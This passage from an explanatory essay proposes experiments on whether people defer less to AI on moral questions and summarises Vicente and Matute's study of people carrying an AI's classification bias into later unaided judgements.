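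New participants would then answer both kinds of question after reading advice for or against a yes. All the advice should be equally long and equally confident, and half of it should give no reasons, because it may be easier to think of a reason for a moral verdict than for a claim about population. Some participants should get the same advice from a person. Without that group, the researchers couldn't tell whether people defer less to AI on moral questions or defer less to everyone. The advice effects might look like this (invented figures):

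| Advisor | Factual questions | Moral questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 40 points | 25 points | 15 points |
| Person | 35 points | 30 points | 5 points |

Here, people follow both advisors less on moral questions. Five points of the 15-point drop for the AI would therefore reflect a general reluctance to take moral advice, and the other 10 would be specific to AI.

If we treat the answers as independent, a study would need about 12,500 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting that 10-point difference. That is about 1,570 answers in each of eight groups (two advisors, two kinds of question and two directions of advice), or roughly 1,600 people answering eight questions each. The study would also need dozens of question pairs, because a result from one pair might depend on something peculiar to Tom or to Chile.

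Matching can also make the questions unrepresentative. If people are usually surer about moral questions than about factual ones, the matched set will contain unusually puzzling moral questions or unusually familiar facts. The experiment would show whether people defer less at the same level of certainty, but not whether they defer less in ordinary life, where greater certainty may be the main thing that protects them. To find that out, researchers would have to sample questions that people really ask chatbots and leave them unmatched. Both results would be useful. If the gap appeared only in the unmatched questions, warnings that AI lacks moral understanding would probably do little to help someone like Dana, who was already unsure.

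### Errors that remain after the AI has gone

A person who often takes advice from an AI may also learn to judge as it does. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with a simulated medical task. Participants saw pictures of tissue with dark and light cells and decided whether each sample showed an invented disease. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark, and for the other half, if most were light.

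Some participants also saw labels from a supposed AI. The labels were right on 50 of 60 samples but always wrong on one type, in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% light. People could see this mistake for themselves, since those who worked without the labels misclassified only about 6% of these samples.

In the second experiment, 199 people classified 60 samples with or without the AI, then another 25 without it. People using the AI got 35% of the misleading type wrong. When they later worked without it, they still got 18% of that type wrong, compared with 5% for people who had never used it. Some samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so the rule gave no answer. People who had used the AI classified 58% of these in the direction of its error, compared with 43% for people who had not.

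In the third experiment, all 197 participants worked both with and without the AI, but in different orders. Those who started with the AI got 37% of the misleading samples wrong, then 33% without it, which wasn't a significant drop. Those who started alone got 7% wrong, then 37% with the AI. Vicente and Matute had expected that working alone first would protect people, but it didn't. About 81% of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes.

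Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have stopped looking closely and needed time to start again, or may have learned a new rule from the AI's labels. The results for the equally mixed samples support the second explanation, because people who were merely inattentive would have no reason to lean in the AI's direction. Vicente and Matute also describe the influence as long-term, but the unaided samples came straight after the aided ones, so the experiments don't show how long it lasted.

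To show that people had inherited an error from the AI, a moral version would need to test them on new cases and use an AI whose verdicts follow a pattern that is wrong on any moral view. A lasting change in people's verdicts, like the one that persisted for two weeks in Lyu's participants, would not be enough, because people might have learned a principle worth keeping.

A researcher could use an irrelevant detail to test whether people adopt a chatbot's moral errors. Suppose a chatbot advises people on 40 short cases of misconduct at work. Most of its verdicts are ordinary, but for half of the participants it judges the same conduct more harshly when the culprit works the night shift, and for the other half when the culprit works the day shift. Everyone then judges new cases without the chatbot, with the shifts assigned at random, and a comparison group judges them without ever having used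 it. If each group of users is harsher on the shift that its chatbot judged more harshly, they have picked up a bias that no moral theory would justify. The researcher should test them again two weeks later and include some cases from outside work to see how far the bias spreads.

People might resist this bias more than Vicente and Matute's participants did, because anyone who notices harsher verdicts on night-shift workers will see that they are unfair. But the bias may be harder to notice. Those participants had a rule for classifying tissue samples and could check the AI's label by looking at the colours. No similar rule determines exactly how wrong it is to pad an expenses claim, so a verdict that is slightly too harsh looks much like a correct one.
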